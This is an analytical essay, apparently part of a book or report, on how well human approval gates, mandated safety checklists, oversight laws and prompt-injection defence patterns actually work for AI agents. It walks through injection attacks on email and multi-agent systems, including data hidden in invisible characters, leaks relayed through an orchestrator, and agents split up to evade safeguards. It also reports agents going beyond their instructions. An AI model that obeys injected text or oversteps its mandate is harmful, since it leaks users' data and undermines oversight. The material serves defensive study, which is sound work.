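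Of 245 actions that went too far, the rules let only 15 run without a prompt, blocked 31 and referred 199 to the user. Users approved two thirds of those 199, whereas people who had to approve everything approved only 40% of the same kinds of action. If the reviewer in the invented example also caught only a third of the harmful requests in the short queue, the selective gate would catch about 27% of all harmful requests, slightly less than the full gate.

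Yan also tested a gate in which an AI model chose which actions to refer to the user. It referred ten, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 54% of those seven, which was no better than when they were asked every time, so a shorter queue did not by itself make people more likely to refuse. The simulated day lasted only a few minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to set in, so these were the best conditions for asking every time. A selective gate may still do better over a long working day. After the initial random assignment, Yan also added people to the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less clean.

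Writing a good rule is also difficult. Yan separately tested an AI model that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that perform a kind of action the rule never allows. No rule based on the kind of command will catch a theft in today's `npm run analyze`. An attacker who knows the rule will also choose actions that it allows, so a capture rate measured on honest mistakes doesn't apply to attacks.

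Even a rule that accounts for the user's wishes makes mistakes. An early version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

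A short approval queue is at least feasible for the most serious actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is one or two in every 200 actions. A rule for irreversible harm would also have to cover reading secrets such as passwords, because a leak can't be undone even though reading changes nothing in the system.

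Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, even though people did much worse than the classifier in the test. The people in the test were clicking through a long series of routine prompts, whereas someone about to change a company's main database has one decision to make and a strong reason to get it right.

### What the context must state

The context in the entry above fits almost every agent. A better version would be:

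An approval gate is suitable when one reviewer gets few enough requests to read them all, the possible harm is clear from each request, and the reviewer knows the work and is free to refuse. Designers should state which harms the gate is meant to catch, what share of them its rule captures, and what share of test requests reviewers catch. If the conditions for a gate aren't met, they should limit what the agent can do.

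The number of requests has to be reported with the time each one takes. At two minutes each, 200 requests take nearly seven hours and 20 take 40 minutes. A team that gives its reviewer half an hour a day can therefore have about 15 requests reviewed a day, even if its policy requires approval for more.

The reviewer must also be able to see the harm in the request. A reviewer can see that a $940 refund on a $94 order is wrong, but can't tell whether `npm run analyze` is harmful without opening the script. For commands like that, a sandbox is the better pattern, because it isolates the agent and limits the damage a bad command can do, even when nobody is paying attention. Holloran likewise advises that if every tool seems to need approval, the agent probably has more access than the job requires.

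Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a mistake and enough independence to act on it. In the programming experiment, beginners missed five of every six hidden defects, so beginners reviewing an agent's actions would need much simpler requests or a second reviewer. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how much the agent gets done has an incentive to approve its requests.

The share of harm that the rule captures is the hardest number to measure, because nobody sees the harmful actions it lets through until something goes wrong. A team can start by counting how many of its past incidents, and how many deliberate attacks on a test system, the rule would have sent to a reviewer. An entry that gives only one figure should label it as coming from accidents or attacks.

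The catch rate should also come with a sample size. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The planted requests should also be rare and come both early and late in the day, because a reviewer who has just been warned is more alert than one who has already approved 50 harmless commands.

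## When does a required safety practice become a formality?

A team that tests its approval gate by planting bad requests among the real ones already wants to know whether the gate works. But many organisations will install a gate because a law, a customer or a manager requires one, and they will only have to show that they have it. Superficial compliance means adopting the visible form of a safety practice without doing the work that makes it effective. The best measurements of it come from surgery, where thousands of hospitals adopted much the same checklist within a few years.

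### How the work drops out

A required safety practice can become a formality when the outcome it is meant to ensure is hard to observe. A bank that buys an AI agent wants to know whether the agent will ever make a ruinous payment, but such payments are rare, and a year without one proves little. So the bank looks for something it can see, such as a human approval step, and asks about it in the contract. This is reasonable at first, because vendors that had an approval step before anyone asked probably cared about safety. Once contracts depend on the answer, careless vendors add the step too. They have no reason to spend more on it than they need to answer yes, so the bank can then learn very little from that answer.

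Suppose an approval screen costs a vendor $5,000 a year, and a trained reviewer with time to read the requests costs another $200,000. The vendor can answer yes with or without the reviewer. The reviewer would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million accident from 2% to 0.5%, an expected saving to the vendor of $75,000 a year. That is less than the reviewer costs, so the vendor has a financial incentive to buy only the screen. This calculation leaves out any harm to the bank's customers.

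Now suppose the bank tests the approval step with obviously bad requests in one year out of five, and cancels a $1 million contract if they get through. A vendor with only a screen can expect to lose another $200,000 a year on average. The reviewer now saves $275,000 and is worth hiring. The bank has changed the vendor's behaviour by checking what the approval step does, without requiring any more features.

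Nobody in this example has to lie. The vendor has an approval step, as the contract says, and may sincerely believe that it helps.

### What a name adds

A named pattern is easy to check for because a buyer can ask about it in a yes-or-no question. A buyer who wants an approval gate can put "Human in the loop?" on a form, and a clerk who has never seen an agent can process the replies. Without the name, the buyer would have to ask how the vendor prevents bad payments and then understand the answer.

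The pattern's name can also help an auditor who has read its entry. A good entry states when the pattern works and how it fails, and the auditor can turn each statement into a question.

| Part of the approval gate entry | Question about the form | Question about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Do payments need approval? | How many requests does each reviewer get in an hour? |
| Solution | Is there an approval screen? | Does the screen show the exact action, and can the action change after approval? |
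| Drawbacks | Is there a log of approvals? | How many planted requests did reviewers refuse last month? |

A vendor can rehearse answers to most of these questions, but the last one requires a number that somebody has to get by testing. An auditor has much less to ask about an entry that lists no drawbacks, like Milosevic and Rabhi's on ReAct.

When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, writing down each person's role and decision thresholds exposed a risk that neither of the two official overseers would end up taking responsibility. On a form that recorded only the number of overseers, two would have looked better than one. Gaube and colleagues were looking for problems, but a vendor filling in the same template to win a contract might describe both roles in impressive detail and leave the problem out.

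### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm that they have the right patient and operation, check that the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges.

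Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. At each hospital, a local investigator led the work with the administrators' support. The researchers told the investigators where care was deficient, and staff learned to use the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance.

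Ontario then provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. From then on, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98%. A coordinator, often a nurse, typically judged whether the team had completed the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before and after the checklist arrived at each of 101 hospitals. Deaths did not fall significantly, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

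A later programme in South Carolina offered much more help. It was voluntary and had twelve parts, according to an abstract by Berry and colleagues in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017). Each hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders, and 14 hospitals had completed the programme by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared them with the state's other hospitals.

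| Hospitals | How the checklist arrived | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in the original study | Research project with local leaders and training | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 101 in Ontario | Public reporting, no required team training | 0.71% | 0.65%, not significant |
| 14 in South Carolina | Completed a voluntary programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 others in South Carolina | Did not complete the programme | 3.50% | 3.71%, not significant |

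The death rates in Ontario and South Carolina are not comparable, partly because most of the Ontario operations were day surgery, while the South Carolina figures cover only inpatients. The changes in those rates are more informative. With over 200,000 operations, the Ontario study was large enough to rule out anything close to a halving of deaths. But its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the small fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify a few extra minutes per operation.

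### Bad adoption or a weak checklist?

In 2019 the *BMJ* published a debate between the two camps, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that selection bias had made the checklist look far better than it is. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande replied that it works when hospitals adopt it properly, and that Ontario's hospitals had not.

Two other objections that Haynes and Gawande made to the Ontario study are weak. They said it measured results too soon, but the original study began collecting its "after" data in the first week of checklist use and still found a large effect. They also said it included too much day surgery, where few patients die, but even among inpatients the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a difference that could easily be chance.

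The objection about adoption is better supported. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011, 17 of them from Ontario. Several said that staff marked the checklist complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said nurses tend to do this because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". Hospitals had also rewritten the checklist to fit their existing routines, which could remove the moments when the team had to talk to each other. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, and those who agreed may have had more complaints than the rest.

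Video recordings can show how staff use a checklist without relying on anyone to complain. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 45 operations in one Danish operating room. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the patients' records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff may have checked other items silently, but saying them aloud is the purpose of the exercise. Staff also knew about the cameras, so the usual figure may be even lower. All 45 teams carried out the first two parts of the checklist, so an inspector who checked only for that would have found full compliance.

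A required paper form can also be on file without being complete. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery, found the mandatory checklist in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had filled in every item in only 22%.

This evidence makes it likely that Ontario's 98% was too high, but not that honest use would have saved many more lives. After a Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, patients whose teams completed every item had less than half the previous odds of dying, while patients with incomplete checklists did no better than before. Urbach and Dimick see selection bias in this comparison. A team rushing a dying patient into surgery is more likely to skip items, so the incomplete group would contain more deaths even if the checklist did nothing.

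They make the same criticism of South Carolina, where deaths did not fall across the state as a whole. Before the programme, the 14 hospitals that completed it had similar death rates and trends to the others, which is reassuring. But a hospital motivated enough to finish a twelve-part programme may well have been improving in other ways too. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may partly pick out "improvers", but reply that even motivated teams need a tool.

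The original study has similar problems. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Its results by hospital are also mixed. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, which plausibly explains why wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At one of the richer hospitals, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked. That figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7%. Perhaps the new conversations between team members made the difference, but the researchers could not measure how often these took place.

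The poorer hospital also shows how scores can mislead. Its staff never completed all six steps for any patient, before or after adopting the checklist, because they hardly ever recorded a proper check of the patient's airway. An inspector who looked only at how often staff completed all six steps would have found no progress at the hospital where complications fell the most.

Two other studies avoid some of these problems. Scotland introduced the checklist in all its acute hospitals, so the results were not limited to hospitals that volunteered. Deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, with no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery, according to the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, which may explain some of the fall. In Norway, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a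 randomised trial in two hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. Urbach and Dimick add that the trial left out patients whose teams had not used the checklist as intended, which would tend to make the checklist look more effective than it was.

The checklist probably does some good when teams use it properly, but much less than the first study suggested. The lesson about compliance depends less on this debate. After June 2010, the compliance figure that Ontario's ministry received was always at least 98%, and the ministry could not tell from it whether hospitals were using a good practice badly or whether they were using it well and the practice itself was weak. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning hospitals either to public reporting alone or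 to reporting with team training, and filming a sample of operations in both groups.

### Laws that require a human overseer

Governments have long responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to check them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Second, requiring this ineffective check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

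Green's remedy is to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They cite Green's warning that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and they agree that overseers can become scapegoats. But they treat these as design failures that organisations can correct with clear roles, suitable training and regular evaluation. They also concede that nobody may be able to supervise systems of many interacting agents in real time, and that such systems may need limits built in before use. Johann Laux, a coauthor, had earlier proposed that institutions start by distrusting the overseers, who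 may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrow safeguards from democratic government.

Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they disagree about who should bear the burden while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the evidence exists, while a policy that only requires an overseer lets the agency start using it immediately. For decisions such as cutting off someone's benefits, Green has the better argument, because the people who bear the risk did not choose it. But the written justification could also become a formality. An agency can hire a consultant to produce one, and officials who want the algorithm will rarely commission the study most likely to block its use.

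### Article 14 and the standards behind it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

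This is better than a bare requirement for a human in the loop, but it doesn't say how to measure "effectively". Gaube and colleagues note that regulators will find it hard to turn such requirements into tests. When a system identifies someone from a distance, for instance by their face, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily check for two signatures, but each person may have relied on the other, as in the hiring example.

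These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the supporting standards were not ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for those standards, including one on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. They had missed their first deadline, in April 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

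The standards matter because of a rule called the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may choose another method, but then they have to show that it satisfies the law, so most companies' lawyers will recommend the standard.

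Suppose the standard on oversight took three patterns from a catalogue: an approval gate, a stop button and an audit log. A company with all three would have little legal reason to do more. A company that preferred to isolate its agent in a sandbox, which might be safer, would have to justify that choice or add the three features anyway. Auditors would learn to look for the three, and customers would copy them into contracts. The catalogue may have offered the patterns as options, but they would become the minimum for everyone, and many companies would do no more. CSIRO's mapping of its patterns to the AI Act has no such legal force, though a busy compliance officer could treat it as if it did.

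A minimum standard still helps where companies would otherwise do nothing, and regulators can challenge a system that follows the standard but turns out to be unsafe. A standard can also require performance. For example, providers could have to plant errors, report what share overseers catch, and state how often they repeat the test. But it is hard to choose a pass mark that suits both a hiring tool and a power station. A committee that can't agree on one will be tempted to list features instead, such as a stop button, because those are easier to agree on.

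### What designers do with a privacy law

Designers already work under a similar law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which among other things governs how websites and apps ask for consent to use personal data. In *Rationalizing Dark Patterns*, Nelissen and Funk (2022) used a role-play called ChoiceBox to study how designers handle it. The 33 participants (30 students and three professionals) played junior designers at a fictional agency. They had seven or eight minutes to sketch a consent screen for each of three clients, all start-ups eager to collect data, and could consult a booklet of GDPR guidelines.

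Most of the 99 designs broke the rule that a consent screen must name everyone who will process the data. Two of the three clients passed data to outside companies, for advertising or for sale in bulk, and few screens mentioned it. Eight designs had the consent boxes already ticked, which the law forbids. Some displayed a large check mark to show that they complied with the GDPR, although most of the designs did not. The check mark was superficial compliance, since it was easy to draw and misled users.

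About a fifth of the participants judged their work by what other websites do rather than by the law. One had seen worse consent pages and reasoned, "If they're working, then mine should work too, right?" A catalogue of common practice could encourage this reasoning, because its known uses include designs that others get away with as well as designs that work.

Nelissen and Funk attribute most of the bad choices to lack of training and experience, not ill will. Nearly all participants could eventually tell whether a design complied when they followed the booklet's checklist, and they used opt-in consent more often after the first client. The sketches were hurried and the clients imaginary, so the study can't show how often working designers break the law. The researchers suspect designers would make worse choices under commercial pressure, since nobody in the role-play pushed participants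 to break the rules. In a real company, though, a lawyer might catch the mistake.

One participant said that "the law should give me some kind of backup as a designer." A junior designer who objects to a client's plan is in a stronger position if they can point to a specific rule. A named oversight pattern could give the same support to an engineer whose manager wants to remove the approval step before a launch.

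### Templates for safety cases

Regulators in some industries ask for a safety case instead of a list of features. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An operator might claim that an agent can't make a ruinous payment, divide this into smaller claims about spending limits, reviewers and logs, and attach test results to each. In principle, a safety case is much harder to fake than a feature, because whoever reviews it can ask whether the evidence supports the claims.

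Engineers soon noticed that they were making the same arguments repeatedly. In 1997 Tim Kelly and John McDermid proposed writing them down as patterns, with advice on when each applies, so that other people could reuse good arguments. Arthur Goemans and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in 2024 with a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each, and uses the model's failures on them to argue that the risk is acceptable. Because the template shows each step, a critic can challenge the choice of tasks without first having to reconstruct the argument. The argument no longer works once a model has those skills.

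The argument against templates draws on the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since argued that the format itself encourages this kind of failure, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

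A template could make this bias worse by supplying the reassuring conclusion in advance and leaving only the evidence to fill in. But the Nimrod's problems came from people who didn't believe there was anything to find, and working without a template would not have helped them. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, plainer and usable by the people operating the aircraft. A template can also include a space beside each claim for the strongest evidence against it. If a reviewer from outside the company had to fill in that space, the developer could no longer complete the form alone.

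## Can safety patterns be proved or tested, and do they still work in combination?

Most oversight patterns are supported only by their authors' testimony. A few patterns for AI agents are also supported by an argument that a certain kind of attack can't succeed, or by an experiment that compares systems with and without the pattern. Critics can check the argument for false assumptions or repeat the experiment.

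The most developed arguments concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads. An agent receives its user's request as text, along with the emails, web pages and files it works on, and its language model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those in the other material. If the agent can search the user's inbox and send messages, one stranger's email may therefore be enough to steal a password.

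Prompt Guard, an entry in the pattern language *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), gives typical advice on this problem. It recommends scanning text for known attack patterns before the model reads it, then logging the attempt and rejecting or cleaning up the text. The entry mentions false alarms and suggests combining it with other patterns, such as a sandbox, but doesn't explain why attackers would use only wordings the scanner can detect. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

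### Six patterns that restrict the agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker can fool the large language model (LLM). Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that achieve this to different degrees, all by taking abilities away from the agent.

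| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trick a user into making a bad request | Developers must foresee every useful action |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the details of a planned action | The agent can't change its plan in response to what it finds |
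| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about one document | The task must split into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | The model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Distort the text that the reading model produces | The planning model works without seeing the content |
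| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that passes through the program | The program must cover every case in advance |
| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Distort whatever the model extracted from the request | The answer can't respond to details in the request |

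With plan-then-execute, an agent that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but can rewrite the body of the email.

The dual LLM pattern keeps the planning model further from the attacker's text. If the reading model finds an address in an email, it stores the address in a variable. The planning model can then issue a command to send a message to whatever the variable contains, and ordinary software fills in the address just before the message is sent.

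These arguments assume that software outside the model enforces the restriction, since a model left to keep to its plan on its own could depart from it. Most of the patterns also assume that the user's request is safe, which is false if the user has pasted in text from a malicious website. And the permitted actions must be harmless in every combination. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant may only find and move files, but an attacker could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

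The paper's abstract claims "provable resistance", but the paper contains informal arguments and ten case studies, with no formal proofs or benchmark results. Some of the arguments hardly need a proof, such as the argument that a model without an email tool can't send email, but the arguments become harder to judge as the agent becomes more useful.

### An email assistant

One case study is an assistant that can read and send a user's email. Suppose the user asks it to search recent emails for the information a sender wants and reply with it. In the message, the sender openly asks for a launch date and hides an instruction to look up planned redundancies.

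The simplest defence is an approval gate, where the user checks the reply before it goes out. A careful user would notice a paragraph about redundancies, but the hidden instruction can tell the agent to encode the information in characters that don't appear on screen.

With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the message, searching recent emails and replying to the sender. The attacker can no longer make it delete anything or write to someone else. But what the assistant searches for depends on the message, so the attacker can still make it search for emails about the redundancies and put the results in the reply.

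In a dual LLM system, the reading model drafts the reply and the planning model sends it without reading it. The reading model can't send anything itself, but it has the search results and can hide some of them in the draft.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect both patterns to reduce this assistant's usefulness only slightly. Neither stops the leak, because the user has asked the agent to send private information to whoever wrote the message. The remaining defence is to control which data may go to whom. CaMeL, a system that implements code-then-execute, tracks where data came from and can block private data from going to anyone who isn't authorised to read it (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Somebody still has to decide who may read what, and most offices have no written rules for this.

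### What a machine-checked proof covers

Dongol used the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute the security of 25 small example agents. Each agent follows a plan fixed in advance, and a monitor outside the model allows or denies every tool call.

The first difficulty is defining a leak, because a useful agent discloses some information on purpose. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never follows instructions in untrusted text. An injection creates a new leak if an attacker can tell two possible values of a secret apart by sending something to the real agent, but couldn't tell them apart by sending anything to the reference agent.

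For example, a user might want an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that gets the assistant to send the calendar leaks nothing new, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the injection also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that code is a new leak.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, which takes tools away from the agent. If the monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, no injection creates a new leak, whatever the plan is and whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The theorem requires that each injection makes only one tool call, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model follows an injection. The monitor must also act promptly, because if an agent reads an email, looks up a secret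 and only then locks its sending tool, an injection can send the secret before the tool is locked.

Another result applies to approval gates. If the user's approval covers the agent's next message whatever it contains, an injection can use that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. Limiting approval to the exact message prevents this leak, though an attacker who can time each step may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply. Practitioners already advise tying approval to the exact action, and Dongol's proof strengthens the case for this. But the proof assumes the approval is trustworthy, so it doesn't help with a reviewer who has stopped reading the messages they approve.

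A machine-checked proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but not in the description of the agent. Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software, including that every tool call goes through the monitor and that a new session clears everything the model remembers from untrusted text. The proofs cover leaks but not other harm, such as deleted files. They also exclude multi-agent systems and agents that choose each step as they go, as in ReAct.

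The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether their guess at a four-digit PIN is right. An attacker can distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so under the definition an injection that reveals the whole PIN creates no new leak, even though guessing it could take 9,999 attempts. Dongol gives a similar example and a stricter definition for such cases. An agent can also be secure in this sense but useless, for example if a monitor denies every call it makes.

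### Formal rules for a clinical trial

Milosevic and Rabhi also promise formal verification for their clinical-trial system. They express its rules as tokens that people and AI agents hold. A "burden" imposes a duty, a "permit" allows an action and an "embargo" forbids one. For example, every AI agent holds an embargo on making the final enrolment decision, and a physician holds the burden of making it.

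They state four properties as formulas and say these can be proved from the specification, but they don't work through a proof. They leave model checking, a standard way to verify such properties automatically, for future work. They also suggest monitoring the tokens while the system runs. Even if all this worked, a good deal would still have to be taken on trust.

| Property | What software could check | What remains a matter of trust |
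|---|---|---|
| No access to patient data without consent | A consent record exists | The patient understood it and has not changed their mind |
| Physicians make enrolment decisions | The decision came from a physician's account | The physician read the case |
| AI agents can't enrol patients | Every AI agent holds the embargo | No agent can reach the enrolment system another way |
| Every action traces to a responsible party | The log leads to a named person or organisation | That party could have prevented the action |

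A physician who approved every recommendation within two seconds would satisfy all four rules. So would a system that never showed the physician an eligible patient, because the rules don't cover omissions. The formal notation is still useful for stating who may do what, and a hospital would want to know at once if an AI agent tried to enrol somebody. But the rules concern authority, and a patient's safety also depends on whether the people with authority make good decisions.

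### Security against usefulness

A restrictive pattern is only worth adopting if the agent can still do its job, and finding that out takes experiments. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. However, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested nine defences and found that lower attack success came with a severe loss of usefulness, partly because the defences blocked legitimate instructions that resembled attacks. Lighter measures, such as marking where untrusted text begins and ends, reduced usefulness only slightly but did little to stop attacks.

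*CapLite* (2026) measures what one component adds. The system extends plan-then-execute with a check that stops untrusted text from supplying the sensitive details of an action. When the researchers removed the check in tests on eight small models, 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 25.6% to 31.2%. The check therefore kept the agents from completing nearly a fifth of the tasks they could otherwise have done. Few attacks succeeded even without it, perhaps partly because models that fail at most of their users' tasks also fail at the attacker's.

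### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents can happen when every part works as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software interpreted the signal as touchdown and switched off the engines. The legs and the software each did what their designers had specified. Leveson therefore wants designers to start with the constraints the whole system must satisfy, then work out how to enforce each one.

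Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent searched a database, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave them both instructions. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the planted text as data and did not act on it. But the orchestrator included the text in its request to the notification agent, which trusts the orchestrator as its user. The notification agent messaged Julie and then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

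The remedy is to send untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, so that it never arrives as part of an instruction. In benchmark tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channel. However, the researchers had already built a working attack on the design with CaMeL on each agent. A low success rate on a benchmark doesn't show that a design is safe, because an attacker needs only one attack that works and it may be one the benchmark's designers didn't think of.

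Attackers can also divide the harmful work themselves. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split a campaign among several AI agents to get around their safeguards.

Two oversight patterns can interfere in a similar way. For example, an email assistant might use both a dual LLM and an approval gate. The planning model receives only a draft's variable name, so an approval screen based on its request reads "Send DRAFT to Priya", and the reviewer can't judge the email's content. The developers fix this by showing the reviewer the full text. The reviewer then notices a strange sentence in a draft, rejects it, and pastes the sentence into the comment box. The planning model treats the reviewer's comments as trusted instructions, so the attacker's text now reaches it as an instruction. This happens even though the reviewer was careful and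 both patterns worked as their entries describe.

Leveson's approach would help here. The constraint is that no outsider's text may reach the planning model as an instruction. A designer who traced every route to that model would find the comment box. The reviewer could then choose from a fixed list of reasons, though this would lose some clarity.

Catalogues rarely warn about problems that arise when patterns are combined. Milosevic and Rabhi use 15 patterns in their clinical-trial system, which makes 105 pairs, and they report no test of how any pair behaves together. Puni's results at Acadia Park suggest that combinations need checking. Testing every pair would be slow and would still miss problems that involve three patterns, so it makes more sense to test the finished system by attacking it.

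### Testing ways to organise a team of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several arrangements that an oversight catalogue might recommend. The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of a program. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers tried five models and ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

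In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other job, a news recommender, the most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to choose between accuracy and views.

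The researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Teams mostly did worse than single agents. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5, not significant | 4.3 |
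| A safety lead who may change any file | 26.4 | 1.5, not significant |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. According to the abstract, both the safety lead and the specification helped, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that the two together helped most reliably. On the news task, a safety lead alone helped less than a group chat. Even with both the lead and the specification, teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored about eight points below a single agent on that task.

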